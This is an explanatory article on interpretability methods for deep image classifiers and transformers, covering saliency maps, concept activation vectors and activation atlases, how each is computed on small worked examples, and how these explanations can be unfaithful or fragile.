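# Saliency maps, concept activation vectors and activation atlases: how they explain deep networks and where they fail

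## What these explanation methods try to explain

Saliency maps, concept activation vectors and activation atlases are methods for explaining how a deep neural network classifies images. A deep neural network is a program that learns a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. It stores what it has learned in millions of numbers, called weights, and nobody can tell why it chose a label just by reading them. Its makers can measure how often it labels photographs correctly and still not know what in a photograph led to the label. Researchers developed the three methods in the 2010s to address this problem. Each method turns part of the network's arithmetic into something a person can inspect, but it is hard to know whether what the person sees accurately describes the network.

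### Inside an image classifier

A digital image enters the network as a list of numbers giving the amounts of red, green and blue in each pixel. The numbers then pass through a series of layers made up of units, also called neurons. A typical unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and applies a fixed function to the sum. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(z, 0)$, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive values unchanged. A unit whose sum is negative therefore contributes nothing to the next layer for that image.

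ReLU is a large part of why deep networks are hard to explain. If the layers only multiplied their inputs by fixed weights and added the results, the network would reduce to a single weighted sum of the pixels. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts from this simpler case, where the size of a pixel's weight gives its importance in every image. In a deep network, a pixel's importance depends on which units are active, and therefore on the rest of the image.

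During training, a program compares the network's answers with the correct labels and gradually adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. Simonyan and colleagues trained their network on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures. Researchers apply the explanation methods after training, when the weights no longer change.

A unit's activation is the number it outputs. Most of the classic work concerns convolutional networks, which apply the same set of units at every position in the image. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) pictures the output of one layer of such a network as a cube, with two axes for the position in the image and a third for the channel, or detector. The channel values at one position form an activation vector, which may hold about 512 numbers. An analyst can also unroll the whole cube into one much longer activation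 vector for the entire image. Either vector is a point in an activation space with one dimension for each number in the vector.

Directions in activation space matter as much as single units. *Feature Visualization* (2017) shows a unit that responds to cats, foxes and car bodies, so it doesn't represent any one idea well. A combination of units is also a direction in this space, and it may correspond better to something a person would name.

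The last layer has one unit for each class, and the output of that unit is the class's logit, its raw score. A formula called softmax then turns the logits $S_c$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}$$

A class's probability can change while its logit stays the same. Suppose "zebra" and "horse" are the only classes, with logits of 3 and 1. Softmax gives zebra a probability of 88%. If the horse logit drops to 0, zebra's probability rises to 95%, although its logit is still 3. Simonyan and colleagues gave this as their reason for using logits to generate pictures of a class, and they also used logits for their saliency maps.

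The gradient gives the rate at which an output changes as each input or activation changes slightly. A small example network has two pixels with values $x_1$ and $x_2$ between 0 and 1, two hidden units $h_1 = \max(x_1 - x_2, 0)$ and $h_2 = \max(x_2, 0)$, and one logit, $h_1 + h_2$. With pixel values of 0.9 and 0.2, the logit is 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9. Brightening the first pixel by 0.01 raises the logit by 0.01. Brightening the second raises $h_2$ and lowers $h_1$ by the same amount, so the logit doesn't change. The gradient is therefore (1, 0). Swapping the pixel values makes $x_1 - x_2$ negative, so ReLU sets $h_1$ to zero and the gradient becomes (0, 1). The network computes the larger of the two pixel values, but its gradient at any one image shows the logit depending on only one of them.

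### What each method is for

People use a saliency map to find out which pixels mattered to a network's output for one image. It is a picture of the scores produced by feature attribution, a family of methods that score each input feature for its part in one output. Simonyan and colleagues framed the task as ranking an image's pixels by their influence on the logit of a given class, and they computed the ranking from the gradient. Some later methods measure each pixel's part against a baseline, a reference input such as a black image. Some of these satisfy completeness, meaning that the attributions add up to the output for the image minus the output for the baseline.

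Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Saliency Maps* that the field has never agreed on what a saliency map should tell its user. Someone looking at a map for a picture of a husky may want to know why the network predicted "husky", why it predicted "husky" rather than "shih-tzu", or why it classified the animal as a dog at all. Fur texture might help explain why the network didn't predict "shih-tzu" but be irrelevant to whether the animal is a dog or a cat. Most methods address only the first question, so a user with a different one in mind can misread an accurate map.

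A map also does not show what the network found at the places it marks. In an example from *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022), the map for an image of a Northern Flicker, a woodpecker, marks the bird's head, especially its black eye and red stripe. The viewer has to guess whether the network responded to the colour of those parts, their shape, or both.

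Concept activation vectors (CAVs) explain a network's predictions in terms of concepts that a person chooses. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) uses them to test how far a network's zebra predictions depend on stripes, which a list of pixels cannot show. The analyst collects images that show the concept and images that do not. A CAV is a direction in a layer's activation space that separates the two sets. The TCAV (Testing with CAVs) score is the share of a class's images whose logit for that class rises when their activations move slightly along the CAV. A score of 0.8 for stripes and zebras would mean that the zebra logit rises for 80% of the zebra images. The score ignores how much the logit rises, so it does not measure how much stripes contribute to the predictions.

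The concept need not be one of the network's classes, and the pictures need not come from its training data. However, the analyst learns only about concepts that somebody thought to test.

An activation atlas does not require anyone to name a concept in advance. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) wanted an overview of everything a layer represents, which studying one image at a time does not provide. The atlas is a two-dimensional chart of images, each standing for an average of many similar activation vectors from one layer. The images are made by feature visualization, which optimizes an image to produce a chosen activation in the network. Carter and colleagues chose to show common combinations of units because these reveal more than single units, much as a list of words reveals more about English than the alphabet does.

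### Local and global explanations

The three methods differ in how much of the network's behaviour they cover. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) gives the usual definitions, in which local interpretability concerns a specific decision of a model and global interpretability concerns its overall decision logic. A saliency map is local. A TCAV score is global in that it covers a whole class, and an activation atlas is global in that it covers a whole layer. This distinction has little to do with the underlying mathematics. For example, Simonyan and colleagues used the gradient of the class score to produce both a saliency map of one photograph and an artificial image representing a whole class.

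Inferring a global explanation from local ones, or the reverse, takes work and is easy to get wrong. Kim and colleagues imagine saliency maps for two photographs of cats, with the ears brighter in one map than in the other. To judge how important ears are to the class "cat", someone would have to look through a great many maps, and would still have only an impression. Conversely, an atlas may show that a layer represents both water and windows, but not which of them decided the label of a given photograph. Achtibat and colleagues say that local maps show "where" the important regions are, while global methods show "what" the network has learned to detect. Their method tries to combine the two.

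Even a global explanation doesn't cover what the network would do with images unlike those it was computed from. A TCAV score summarizes gradients taken at a set of images from one class, and an activation atlas summarizes a sample of activations, which Carter and colleagues collected from a million ImageNet photographs. Local explanations, which address one case at a time, are more common in practice. *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023) attributes this to the difficulty of global explanations, which have to relate all of a model's predictions to one another.

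### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the network computes, and plausible if it convinces a person. It can have either property without the other, as a collection of bird pictures illustrates.

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) introduced Waterbirds, an artificial dataset made by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds of water or land. The network's task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, but in the training images waterbirds mostly appear over water and landbirds over land. Of 4,795 training images, only 56 show a waterbird on land. *ExMap* (2024) reports that the background matches the bird in 95% of the training images. The background is thus a spurious feature, which means that it correlates with the label in the training data but is not part of what the label means.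 A network that used only the background would still classify about 95% of the training images correctly.

Suppose a network has learned to identify gulls by the water behind them, and a saliency map for a gull over the sea traces the bird's outline. The map is plausible, since a person would also have looked at the gull, but it is wrong because the network relied on the water. A map that marked the waves would be faithful, though a viewer who did not know about the shortcut might well conclude that the method had failed.

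In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithful explanations from plausible ones for networks that process language, and their argument also applies to images. They hold that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Human approval therefore measures plausibility. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case, because it encourages unfounded trust.

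An explanation can help users make better decisions without reflecting the model's reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would do better at their task, even though none of the highlights showed why the model made its decision. The example is extreme, but in a user study it is easy to mistake an explanation that helps people for one that is true.

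It is still unclear what would count as a direct measurement of faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls this an open validation problem, because researchers can assess faithfulness only through proxies that rest on different assumptions and can disagree. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against classifying methods as simply faithful or unfaithful, because any explanation simpler than the network loses something, so a critic can always find a counterexample. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs. In applied work, *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) notes that a map's visual plausibility does not establish that it reflects the network's evidence, and then tests its own maps by deleting pixels.

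### Three ways to be fragile

Researchers often call explanations fragile, and they use the word for at least three different faults.

**An explanation can change even when the network's behaviour does not.** In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) call an interpretation fragile if someone can make a second image that looks the same to a person and receives the same label, but gets a substantially different explanation. In their example, a network labels a pathology image malignant, and a doctor uses the saliency map to decide where to take a biopsy. The doctor would be alarmed if the map for an indistinguishable image highlighted different tissue. In a related case, two networks make the same decisions but receive different explanations.

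An explanation can change sharply between two nearly identical inputs and still be correct for both. In the two-pixel network above, pixel values of 0.51 and 0.50 give a logit of 0.51 and a gradient of (1, 0). Values of 0.50 and 0.51 give the same logit and a gradient of (0, 1). The gradient is correct both times, even though all the importance has moved from the first pixel to the second. Ghorbani and colleagues offer a similar intuition for deep networks, whose decision boundaries consist of many nearly straight pieces with sharp bends between them. The instability may therefore come from the network rather than the method, but it is still a problem for the doctor.

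An explanation can fail by staying the same when the network changes. Suppose someone replaces all of a network's weights with random numbers, erasing everything it learned. If the saliency map still outlines a bird in a photograph, the outline cannot be evidence of learning, and it may come more from the edges in the image. This fault is harder to notice in ordinary use, because each map looks fine on its own.

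*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a closely related problem and names it after a 2009 neuroscience study. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found brain regions that predicted emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number. In AI, a "dead salmon" is an explanation that an analysis produces for a system with no relevant mechanism, such as a network with random weights.

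**The explanation depends on arbitrary choices by the analyst.** Carter and colleagues warn that an atlas can look different with another grid size or another algorithm for flattening activation space into two dimensions. A CAV depends on which pictures are in the negative set, and some saliency maps depend on the baseline. This dependence is a problem when nobody can justify the setting that determines the result. But the map should change when an analyst asks about "shih-tzu" instead of "husky", because that is a different question.

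*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four causes of such symptoms. An estimate may vary from run to run. The form of explanation may fit the network badly. Several incompatible explanations may fit it equally well. Or the quantity measured may not be the one the claim is about, as when someone finds information about a concept in a layer and concludes that the network uses it. Repetition and statistical corrections help with run-to-run variation. They help much less when several explanations fit equally well, because the analyst's settings then determine which one is chosen. The paper regards this ambiguity as the deeper problem.

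### Uses of explanations and ways of checking them

How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. An engineer debugging a classifier can treat a map as a hint. If it suggests that the network relies on water, the engineer can test the network on photos of ducks on grass, and a false lead wastes only an afternoon. Searching for spurious features works much the same way, but a misleadingly tidy map does more harm there because it gives people no reason to look further.

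Medicine and audit leave less room for error. Kim and colleagues applied their method to a network that predicts diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, to compare what the network relies on with what a specialist would. Ghorbani and colleagues mention lenders and borrowers who want to know why an algorithm labelled someone a credit risk, and Achtibat and colleagues cite government regulation as another source of demand for explanations. A patient, a borrower or an inspector usually cannot rerun the network on fresh cases, so they need the explanation to be faithful without further checks.

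The true reasons for an ordinary trained network's outputs are unknown, so researchers test explanations indirectly. Some prove mathematically what a kind of saliency map can and cannot reveal. Others randomize a network's weights and compare the maps before and after, try to make an explanation misleading, or repeat an analysis with different settings. Some train a network on data with a planted shortcut, so they know in advance what a correct explanation should show. Researchers also remove the pixels that a map marks and measure how far the network's output falls, and they test whether people, including doctors, perform better when given explanations. Most of the classic studies date from 2017 to 2023 and concern image classifiers, while work from 2025 and 2026 applies some of the same tests to newer kinds of network.

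## How saliency maps are computed

Some saliency methods pass a signal backwards through the network, from a class's logit to the pixels. Others change parts of the image and record how the output responds. Many of them began as repairs to a fault in an earlier method, and a function with two inputs is enough to show several of those faults:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min(1,\; x_1 + x_2)$$

The output equals the sum of the two inputs until that sum reaches 1, then stays at 1. A small network can compute this function with one hidden unit, $h = \max(1 - x_1 - x_2, 0)$, and the output $1 - h$. The output is 1 at the input (2, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0), so the rise to explain is 1. At the input, $1 - x_1 - x_2$ is −2, so $h$ is 0.

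### The gradient and saturation

Simonyan and colleagues approximated the network near a given image $I_0$ by a weighted sum of the pixels, $S_c(I) \approx w^T I + b$. The weights are the gradient of the logit at that image:

$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

A colour pixel has three gradients, one each for red, green and blue, and "Deep Inside Convolutional Networks" uses the largest absolute value as the pixel's score. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, finds all of them in a single pass from the output back to the image, so a gradient map takes very little computation.

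In the example, the gradient is (0, 0) because a slight change to either input leaves the output at 1. Researchers call this saturation: the output has levelled off, so small changes to an input have no effect even though the input matters a great deal overall. The gradient correctly describes small changes, but the resulting map is blank and doesn't explain why the output is 1 rather than 0.

Gradient times input multiplies each input's gradient by its value, $x_i \, \partial S_c / \partial x_i$. In a linear model, where the output is a weighted sum of the inputs, this product is exactly what the input adds to the output. *Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes it as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero, and reports that it improved the maps considerably. It doesn't help with saturation, because when the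 gradient is zero, the product is zero whatever the input's value.

The contribution that gradient × input assigns to an input can also jump when the input barely changes. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives the example of a single ReLU unit that subtracts 10 from its input. The input gets no credit just below 10, but just above 10 it gets a contribution of slightly more than 10 and the constant gets −10, although the output has barely risen above zero.

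### Dividing up the whole output

Integrated gradients deals with saturation by collecting gradients all the way from the baseline to the input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define the attribution of feature $i$, for an input $x$ and a baseline $x'$, as

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

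In the example, the path runs in a straight line from (0, 0) to (2, 1). At a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along, the inputs sum to $3\alpha$, which reaches 1 when $\alpha$ is 1/3. The gradient is (1, 1) up to that point and (0, 0) afterwards, so its average over the path is 1/3 for each input. Multiplying by the changes in the inputs, 2 and 1, gives attributions of 2/3 and 1/3. The first input gets twice as much credit because it changed by twice as much. The attributions add up to 1, as completeness requires.

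A computer approximates the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the result within 5%, and they advise checking that the attributions add up to the right total and using more points if they don't. In the example, 20 points give (0.6, 0.3), which falls 10% short, while 300 give (0.66, 0.33). Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black baseline for images, though the choice of baseline can change the map considerably. Completeness also doesn't guarantee that the credit has gone to the right pixels.

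DeepLIFT (Shrikumar et al., 2017) also uses a baseline but needs only one backward pass after the network has processed the input and the baseline. It compares each unit's activation with its activation at the baseline. Its Rescale rule replaces the gradient used in backpropagation with the change in a unit's output divided by the change in its input. In the example, the sum inside the hidden unit goes from 1 to −2, a change of −3, and the unit's output goes from 1 to 0, a change of −1, so the ratio is 1/3. The weights before and after the unit are both −1 and multiply to 1, so the contributions are 2 × 1/3 and 1 × 1/3, the same as with integrated gradients.

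The two methods always agree in a network with a single hidden layer. In deeper networks they can differ, and Sundararajan and colleagues show that DeepLIFT can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function. DeepLIFT removes the jump at 10, because the input's contribution grows smoothly from zero. But when a network computes the smaller of two inputs, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives all the credit to the smaller one. Shrikumar and colleagues added a second rule, RevealCancel, which treats positive and negative contributions separately so that both inputs can receive some credit.

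Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is older and needs no baseline. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, wanted to break a prediction down into the contributions of single pixels. LRP starts with the output as a quantity of "relevance" and hands it back layer by layer. Each unit $j$ divides its relevance $R_j$ among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each one sent:

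$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j} + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}\big)}\; R_j, \qquad z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of unit $i$, $w_{ij}$ is the weight of its connection to $j$, and $\varepsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. If a unit with relevance 6 received 2 from one unit and 1 from another, it passes 4 back to the first and 2 back to the second. Apart from the effects of $\varepsilon$ and the constants that units add to their sums, the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer.

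Shrikumar and colleagues proved in 2016 that in a network of ReLU-like units this basic rule reduces to gradient times input, provided that the constants count as contributors and $\varepsilon$ is negligible. The activations in the numerators and denominators cancel from one layer to the next, leaving only the input and the product of the weights. In the example, LRP gives (0, 0) because all the relevance goes to the constant 1 in the output $1 - h$. Practitioners therefore often mix rules. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, which applies LRP to tissue images, uses the $\varepsilon$ rule in the last layer and a different rule in the convolutional layers.

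### Noise and sharper pictures

Gradient maps look grainy, with bright pixels scattered over places that mean nothing to a person. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that gradients fluctuate over tiny distances. They moved from one image towards a copy that no person could tell from it, and the gradient for a single pixel swung widely along the way while the network kept giving the right label. Their remedy is to average the maps of many noisy copies:

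$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{1}^{n} M_c\big(x + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)\big)$$

Noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked well. Using more than about 50 noisy copies made little visible difference, so each smoothed map requires computing about 50 gradient maps. Smilkov and colleagues judged the results by eye because they had no correct maps for comparison. They did not determine whether the graininess of the original maps was an artefact or a true description of the network.

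SmoothGrad does little about saturation unless the noise is large enough to move some copies of the input onto the slope. If the inputs in the example range from 0 to 2, 20% noise has a standard deviation of 0.4, and only about one copy in 5,000 has a sum below 1, so the map stays blank. With a standard deviation of 1, about 8% of the copies reach the slope and the result is roughly (0.08, 0.08). But large noise can push pixel values outside the valid range, and *AdaptGrad* (2024) traces some of the graininess that remains in SmoothGrad maps to such copies.

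DeconvNet and guided backpropagation produce sharper pictures by changing how the signal passes backwards through ReLU units. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, designed DeconvNet to find what pattern in an image had activated a given unit. It runs the network's operations in reverse. Simonyan and colleagues showed that this amounts to backpropagation except at the ReLU units. If $z$ is a unit's input during classification and $R$ is the signal arriving from the layer above, the signal passed down is:

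- gradient: $R$ if $z > 0$, otherwise 0
- DeconvNet: $R$ if $R > 0$, otherwise 0
- guided backpropagation: $R$ if $z > 0$ and $R > 0$, otherwise 0

A max-pooling layer keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, and DeconvNet relies on a record of where each of those values was. In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) built a network without max-pooling layers, and DeconvNet produced no recognizable pictures of that network's higher layers. Guided backpropagation produced recognizable ones because the pattern of active ReLU units supplied the missing information about the image. Both methods take a single backward pass.

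Because both methods discard negative signals, they can miss inputs that affect the output. They give (0, 0) in the example, and they would also give it at (0.3, 0.2), where the true gradient is (1, 1), because the signal reaching the hidden unit is −1. The result also depends on how the network is written. For inputs that are not negative, $\max(x_1 + x_2, 0) - \max(x_1 + x_2 - 1, 0)$ is the same function, yet guided backpropagation now gives (1, 1) at the input (2, 1). Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues found in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) that guided backpropagation's pictures, though attractive, barely change when the network's weights are replaced with random ones.

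### Maps from a late layer

In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the guided backpropagation maps for "cat" and "dog" look almost the same. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, wanted maps that depend on the class in question, so they went back only as far as the last convolutional layer, whose channels respond to things like object parts but still keep track of position. Grad-CAM first averages the gradient of the logit $y^c$ over all $Z$ positions of each channel $A^k$, which gives the channel a weight. It then adds up the weighted channels and sets negative values to zero:

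$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The final ReLU in Grad-CAM keeps only evidence in favour of the class. Without it, the maps sometimes marked other objects too. An earlier method, class activation mapping (CAM), produced similar maps, but only for networks with a particular final layer. Other networks had to be rebuilt and retrained. Grad-CAM works on a trained network without changing it, and takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass.

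The Grad-CAM map is coarse, with only 14 × 14 cells in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used. Software then stretches it over the image. They also proposed Guided Grad-CAM, which restores fine detail by multiplying the stretched map by a guided backpropagation map. When they used the maps to draw boxes around objects, Grad-CAM's boxes were wrong 56.5% of the time and the gradient's were wrong 61.1% of the time. However, this test measures how well a map locates the object, so a network that relies on the background should fail it.

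Saturation also affects Grad-CAM. The method needs a layer with spatial positions, which the two-input function lacks. But if 2 and 1 were the activations of one channel at two positions, both gradients would be zero, so the channel's weight, which is their average, would also be zero and the map would be blank.

### Removing parts of the input

Perturbation methods need no gradients. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across an image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square covered the face of a Pomeranian dog, that probability dropped, and the network's answer became "tennis ball" while the dog's ball was still visible. The method is easy to understand but requires a separate run of the network for every position. It can also miss inputs that duplicate each other. In the example, setting either input to zero leaves the output at 1, so neither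 seems to matter.

LIME removes several parts at once. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) as a way to explain any classifier, whatever is inside it. For an image, LIME

1. divides the picture into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels;
2. greys out random sets of patches and runs the network on each altered image;
3. fits a weighted sum of the patches to the network's outputs, counting altered images more if they are closer to the original.

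Each patch's score is its fitted weight. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) gives the default settings as 50 superpixels and 1,000 altered images, so one map takes 1,000 runs of the network. Because greyed-out images are unrealistic, the paper fills the removed patches with generated content instead.

The example has only four possible images. The output is 0 with both inputs removed and 1 in the other three cases. If all four count equally, the best fit gives each input 0.5. But LIME gives less weight to images far from the original, and only the farthest image changes the output. With weights of 1 for the original, 0.5 for each image with one input removed and 0.1 for the image with both removed, the scores fall to 0.2 each. Sundararajan and colleagues raised the general objection that nothing guarantees LIME's samples leave the flat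 part of the function.

SHAP replaces LIME's hand-picked weights with ones derived from game theory. Lundberg and Lee, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), build on the Shapley value, a rule for dividing a payment among players who earned it together. Starting from the baseline, one adds the features one at a time in some order and notes how much the output rises with each. A feature's Shapley value is its average rise over all possible orders:

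$$\phi_i = \sum_{A \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|A|!\,(n - |A| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[f(A \cup \{i\}) - f(A)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ features and $f(A)$ is the output with only the features in $A$ present. In the example, whichever input comes first raises the output from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 1/2.

An exact calculation requires the output for every subset of features, as *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values* (2022) notes. That is $2^{50}$ subsets for 50 superpixels, more than a quadrillion. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP estimates the values from a sample, using the same kind of fit as LIME. It gives an image with $k$ of its $M$ patches present the weight

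$$\pi = \frac{M - 1}{\binom{M}{k}\,k\,(M - k)}$$

The weight is infinite when no patch or every patch is present, so the fit must match the output exactly in those two cases. This makes the scores complete. A faster variant, DeepSHAP, averages DeepLIFT scores over several baselines. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) describes expected gradients, which does the same for integrated gradients.

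| Method | Scores at (2, 1) | Typical cost of one map |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient; gradient times input | (0, 0) | One backward pass |
| Integrated gradients | (2/3, 1/3) | 20 to 300 backward passes |
| SmoothGrad, standard deviation 1 | about (0.08, 0.08) | About 50 backward passes |
| DeconvNet; guided backpropagation | (0, 0) | One backward pass |
| LRP, $\varepsilon$ rule | (0, 0) | One backward pass |
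| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | (2/3, 1/3) | One backward pass |
| Grad-CAM, inputs as one channel | (0, 0) | Part of a backward pass |
| Removing one input at a time | (0, 0) | One run per region |
| LIME, equal weights | (0.5, 0.5) | About 1,000 runs |
| SHAP, exact | (0.5, 0.5) | $2^n$ runs for $n$ features |

Integrated gradients and SHAP both account for the whole rise of 1 but divide it differently. Integrated gradients reflects that the first input is larger, while the Shapley value reflects that either input alone would have been enough. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a similar case and say that preferring one answer over the other is somewhat subjective.

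### Drawing the map

These methods produce a value for each of a pixel's three colour channels, and the three values have to be combined into one score to draw the map. Simonyan and colleagues took the largest absolute value, whereas Shrikumar and colleagues added the values in their 2016 paper. If red contributes +0.5, blue −0.5 and green 0, the pixel is bright under the first convention and invisible under the second.

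Scaling also affects how a map looks. A few pixels usually have far larger gradients than the rest, and Smilkov and colleagues found that a map can come out almost entirely black unless the software caps the largest gradients, for instance at the 99th percentile. Most software also rescales each map to a fixed range, so a map whose largest attribution is 0.009 can look as bright as one whose largest is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues, who rescaled their maps to between −1 and 1, note that a picture usually cannot show completeness anyway.

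Many saliency maps show absolute values and drop the sign. This makes sense for raw gradients because the sign only indicates whether pixels should get brighter or darker to raise the class score. Smilkov and colleagues give the example of a ball, which produces positive gradients when it is white on a dark background and negative ones when it is dark on a bright background, although both are evidence for "ball". They found absolute values clearer for ImageNet photographs, but the sign was informative for handwritten digits, which are always white on black.

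In methods that divide the output among the pixels, a negative score means that the pixel lowered the output relative to the baseline. Dropping the sign makes evidence against a class look like evidence for it. For $x_1 - x_2$ at the input (1, 1), the attributions are (1, −1), and in absolute values the two inputs look equally important. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, the edges of the damaged spots in the retina received positive attributions and the interiors negative ones, so they concluded that the network focused on the boundaries. Absolute values would have shown each spot as a uniform bright patch.

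A two-colour scale shows the sign of each value, but the meaning of the colours varies between maps. The tissue maps made with LRP use red for evidence in favour of the class and blue for evidence against it. In one figure by Selvaraju and colleagues, important regions are red in the Grad-CAM maps but blue in the occlusion maps beside them, where the colour shows how far the score fell when each region was covered.

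Multiplying a saliency map by the input image makes it crisper, but Smilkov and colleagues warn that the crispness may come from edges in the image itself. If black has the value 0, a black ball always gets a score of zero, however much the network depends on it. Integrated gradients with a black baseline has the same problem, because the factor $x_i - x'_i$ is zero for black pixels.

### Transformers and language models

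Most language models and many newer image classifiers are transformers. A transformer divides its input into tokens, which are pieces of text or square patches of an image, and represents each one by a vector. Each attention layer mixes these vectors, so that the new vector at position $i$ includes a weighted average $\sum_j A_{ij} v_j$ of vectors computed from all positions. The network calculates the weights $A_{ij}$ from the input.

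Saliency methods were applied to text before transformers existed. *What is relevant in a text document?* applied LRP to text classifiers, and Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that sorts questions by the type of answer they need. Their baseline was vectors of zeros, which correspond to no words. Sensible phrases received high attributions, such as "how many" for numerical answers, but so did the name "Charles" for "yes or no" answers. For a translation system, they computed a separate attribution for each output word, using 100 to 1,000 points because the network was so nonlinear. The same approach works for today's language models. An analyst chooses one output token, computes attributions for its logit and adds up the scores within each input token's vector. Explaining a long answer therefore requires a separate map for each output token.

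Sundararajan and colleagues warned against reading attention weights, which the network already computes for every prediction, as a saliency map. In the networks of 2017, information could also travel by other routes. Information can bypass attention in transformers too, because each layer adds its result to the vector it received.

Gradients are easy to compute in a transformer, but gradient times input gives the wrong totals. Suppose an attention weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 4 to give 2. The gradient is 4 for the weight and 0.5 for the value, so each gets a score of 2, and the total is 4, twice the actual output. Normalization layers cause undercounting instead. They rescale each vector to a standard size, so doubling the vector doesn't change the result, and the scores of its entries always add up to zero.

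Versions of LRP for transformers add rules for these operations. One approach treats the attention weights as constants and passes all the relevance to the values, which receive the full 2 in this case. Another splits the relevance equally between the attention weights and the values, then propagates the weights' share back to the tokens that determined them. Both preserve the total, but only the second assigns relevance to a token for directing attention to other tokens. For normalization layers, a common rule treats the rescaling factor as a constant.

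Researchers also score a network's internal features by multiplying each feature's activation by the gradient of the output with respect to it, $a_k\,\partial S/\partial a_k$. This estimates how much the output would fall if the feature were switched off. One backward pass scores every feature, while switching them off one by one would take a separate run for each. But the estimate again fails when the output is saturated. In the example, the sum $x_1 + x_2$ is an internal feature with an activation of 3 and a gradient of 0, so its score is 0, although switching it off would take the output from 1 to 0. These scores are therefore better for shortlisting features than for the final measurement of their effects.

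Image transformers have no convolutional layer, so to apply Grad-CAM, analysts first arrange the patch vectors in a grid and treat each vector component as a channel. Kuroki and Yamasaki (2025), in *CE-FAM*, do this for a widely used vision transformer. This approach relies on each vector still describing mainly its own patch after many layers of mixing, which isn't guaranteed. The older perturbation methods also remain in use. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) examines how the division into superpixels affects LIME on scanned documents.

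### Maps that name concepts

Several recent methods are meant to show what the network detected in the places a saliency map marks. CE-FAM adds a small side network that takes the classifier's activations as input and is trained to imitate CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The side network can then score any concept described in words. CE-FAM applies the Grad-CAM formula to this concept score instead of the class score, so the map shows where the concept is.

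Such a map does not show whether the classifier uses the concept, so Kuroki and Yamasaki test that separately. They rank the channels by gradient times activation for the concept, replace the top channels one after another with an average value, and record how far the class probability falls.

Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, start from concept activation vectors, which their method computes from automatically selected image regions. Averaging a vector over positions gives each channel $h$ a weight $v_{k,h}$ for concept $k$. A weighted sum of the channels then yields a map $M_k$ of where the concept appears, with values from 0 to 1. ConEx multiplies this by the LRP relevance $S_h^c$ of the channels associated with the concept:

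$$\mathrm{CIM}^c_k = M_k \cdot \sum_h \mathrm{ReLU}(v_{k,h})\, S^c_h$$

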